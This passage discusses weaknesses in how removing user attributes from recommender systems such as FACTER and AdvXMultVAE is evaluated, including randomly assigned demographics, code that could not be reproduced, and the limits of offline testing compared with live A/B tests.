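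The Amazon reviews in the FACTER experiments include no demographics. Following earlier work, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues randomly assigned each reviewer a gender, age and occupation, in the proportions found in MovieLens-1M. These labels have no real link to taste, so hiding them need not reduce accuracy. "No loss of accuracy" on this dataset is therefore a much weaker result than it sounds.

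Missing or outdated software also makes some results hard to check. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues wanted to include UP5, but its trained models weren't available and its public code no longer worked with their setup, so they could only quote the UP5 figures from the original FACTER paper.

Even with perfect data, an offline test measures how well a recommender guesses choices that people have already made. If a user would have loved a film but never came across it, recommending it counts as a mistake. This matters more for attribute removal than for most changes to a recommender, because the records may reflect past steering, as when a shop has advertised science toys only to boys. Some of the measured loss may therefore not harm users. But users might also find the new lists bland and leave, which past records wouldn't show.

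The tests of Ganhör and colleagues' method, AdvXMultVAE and LEGO all used recorded behaviour. A live test would randomly assign users to the cleaned or the original recommender, then compare what each group watches and whether they come back. The existing tests also cover a single trained model, whereas a real service keeps retraining on new histories. Those histories will again reflect who the users are, so an operator would have to repeat the removal, and the accuracy loss could change from one round to the next.
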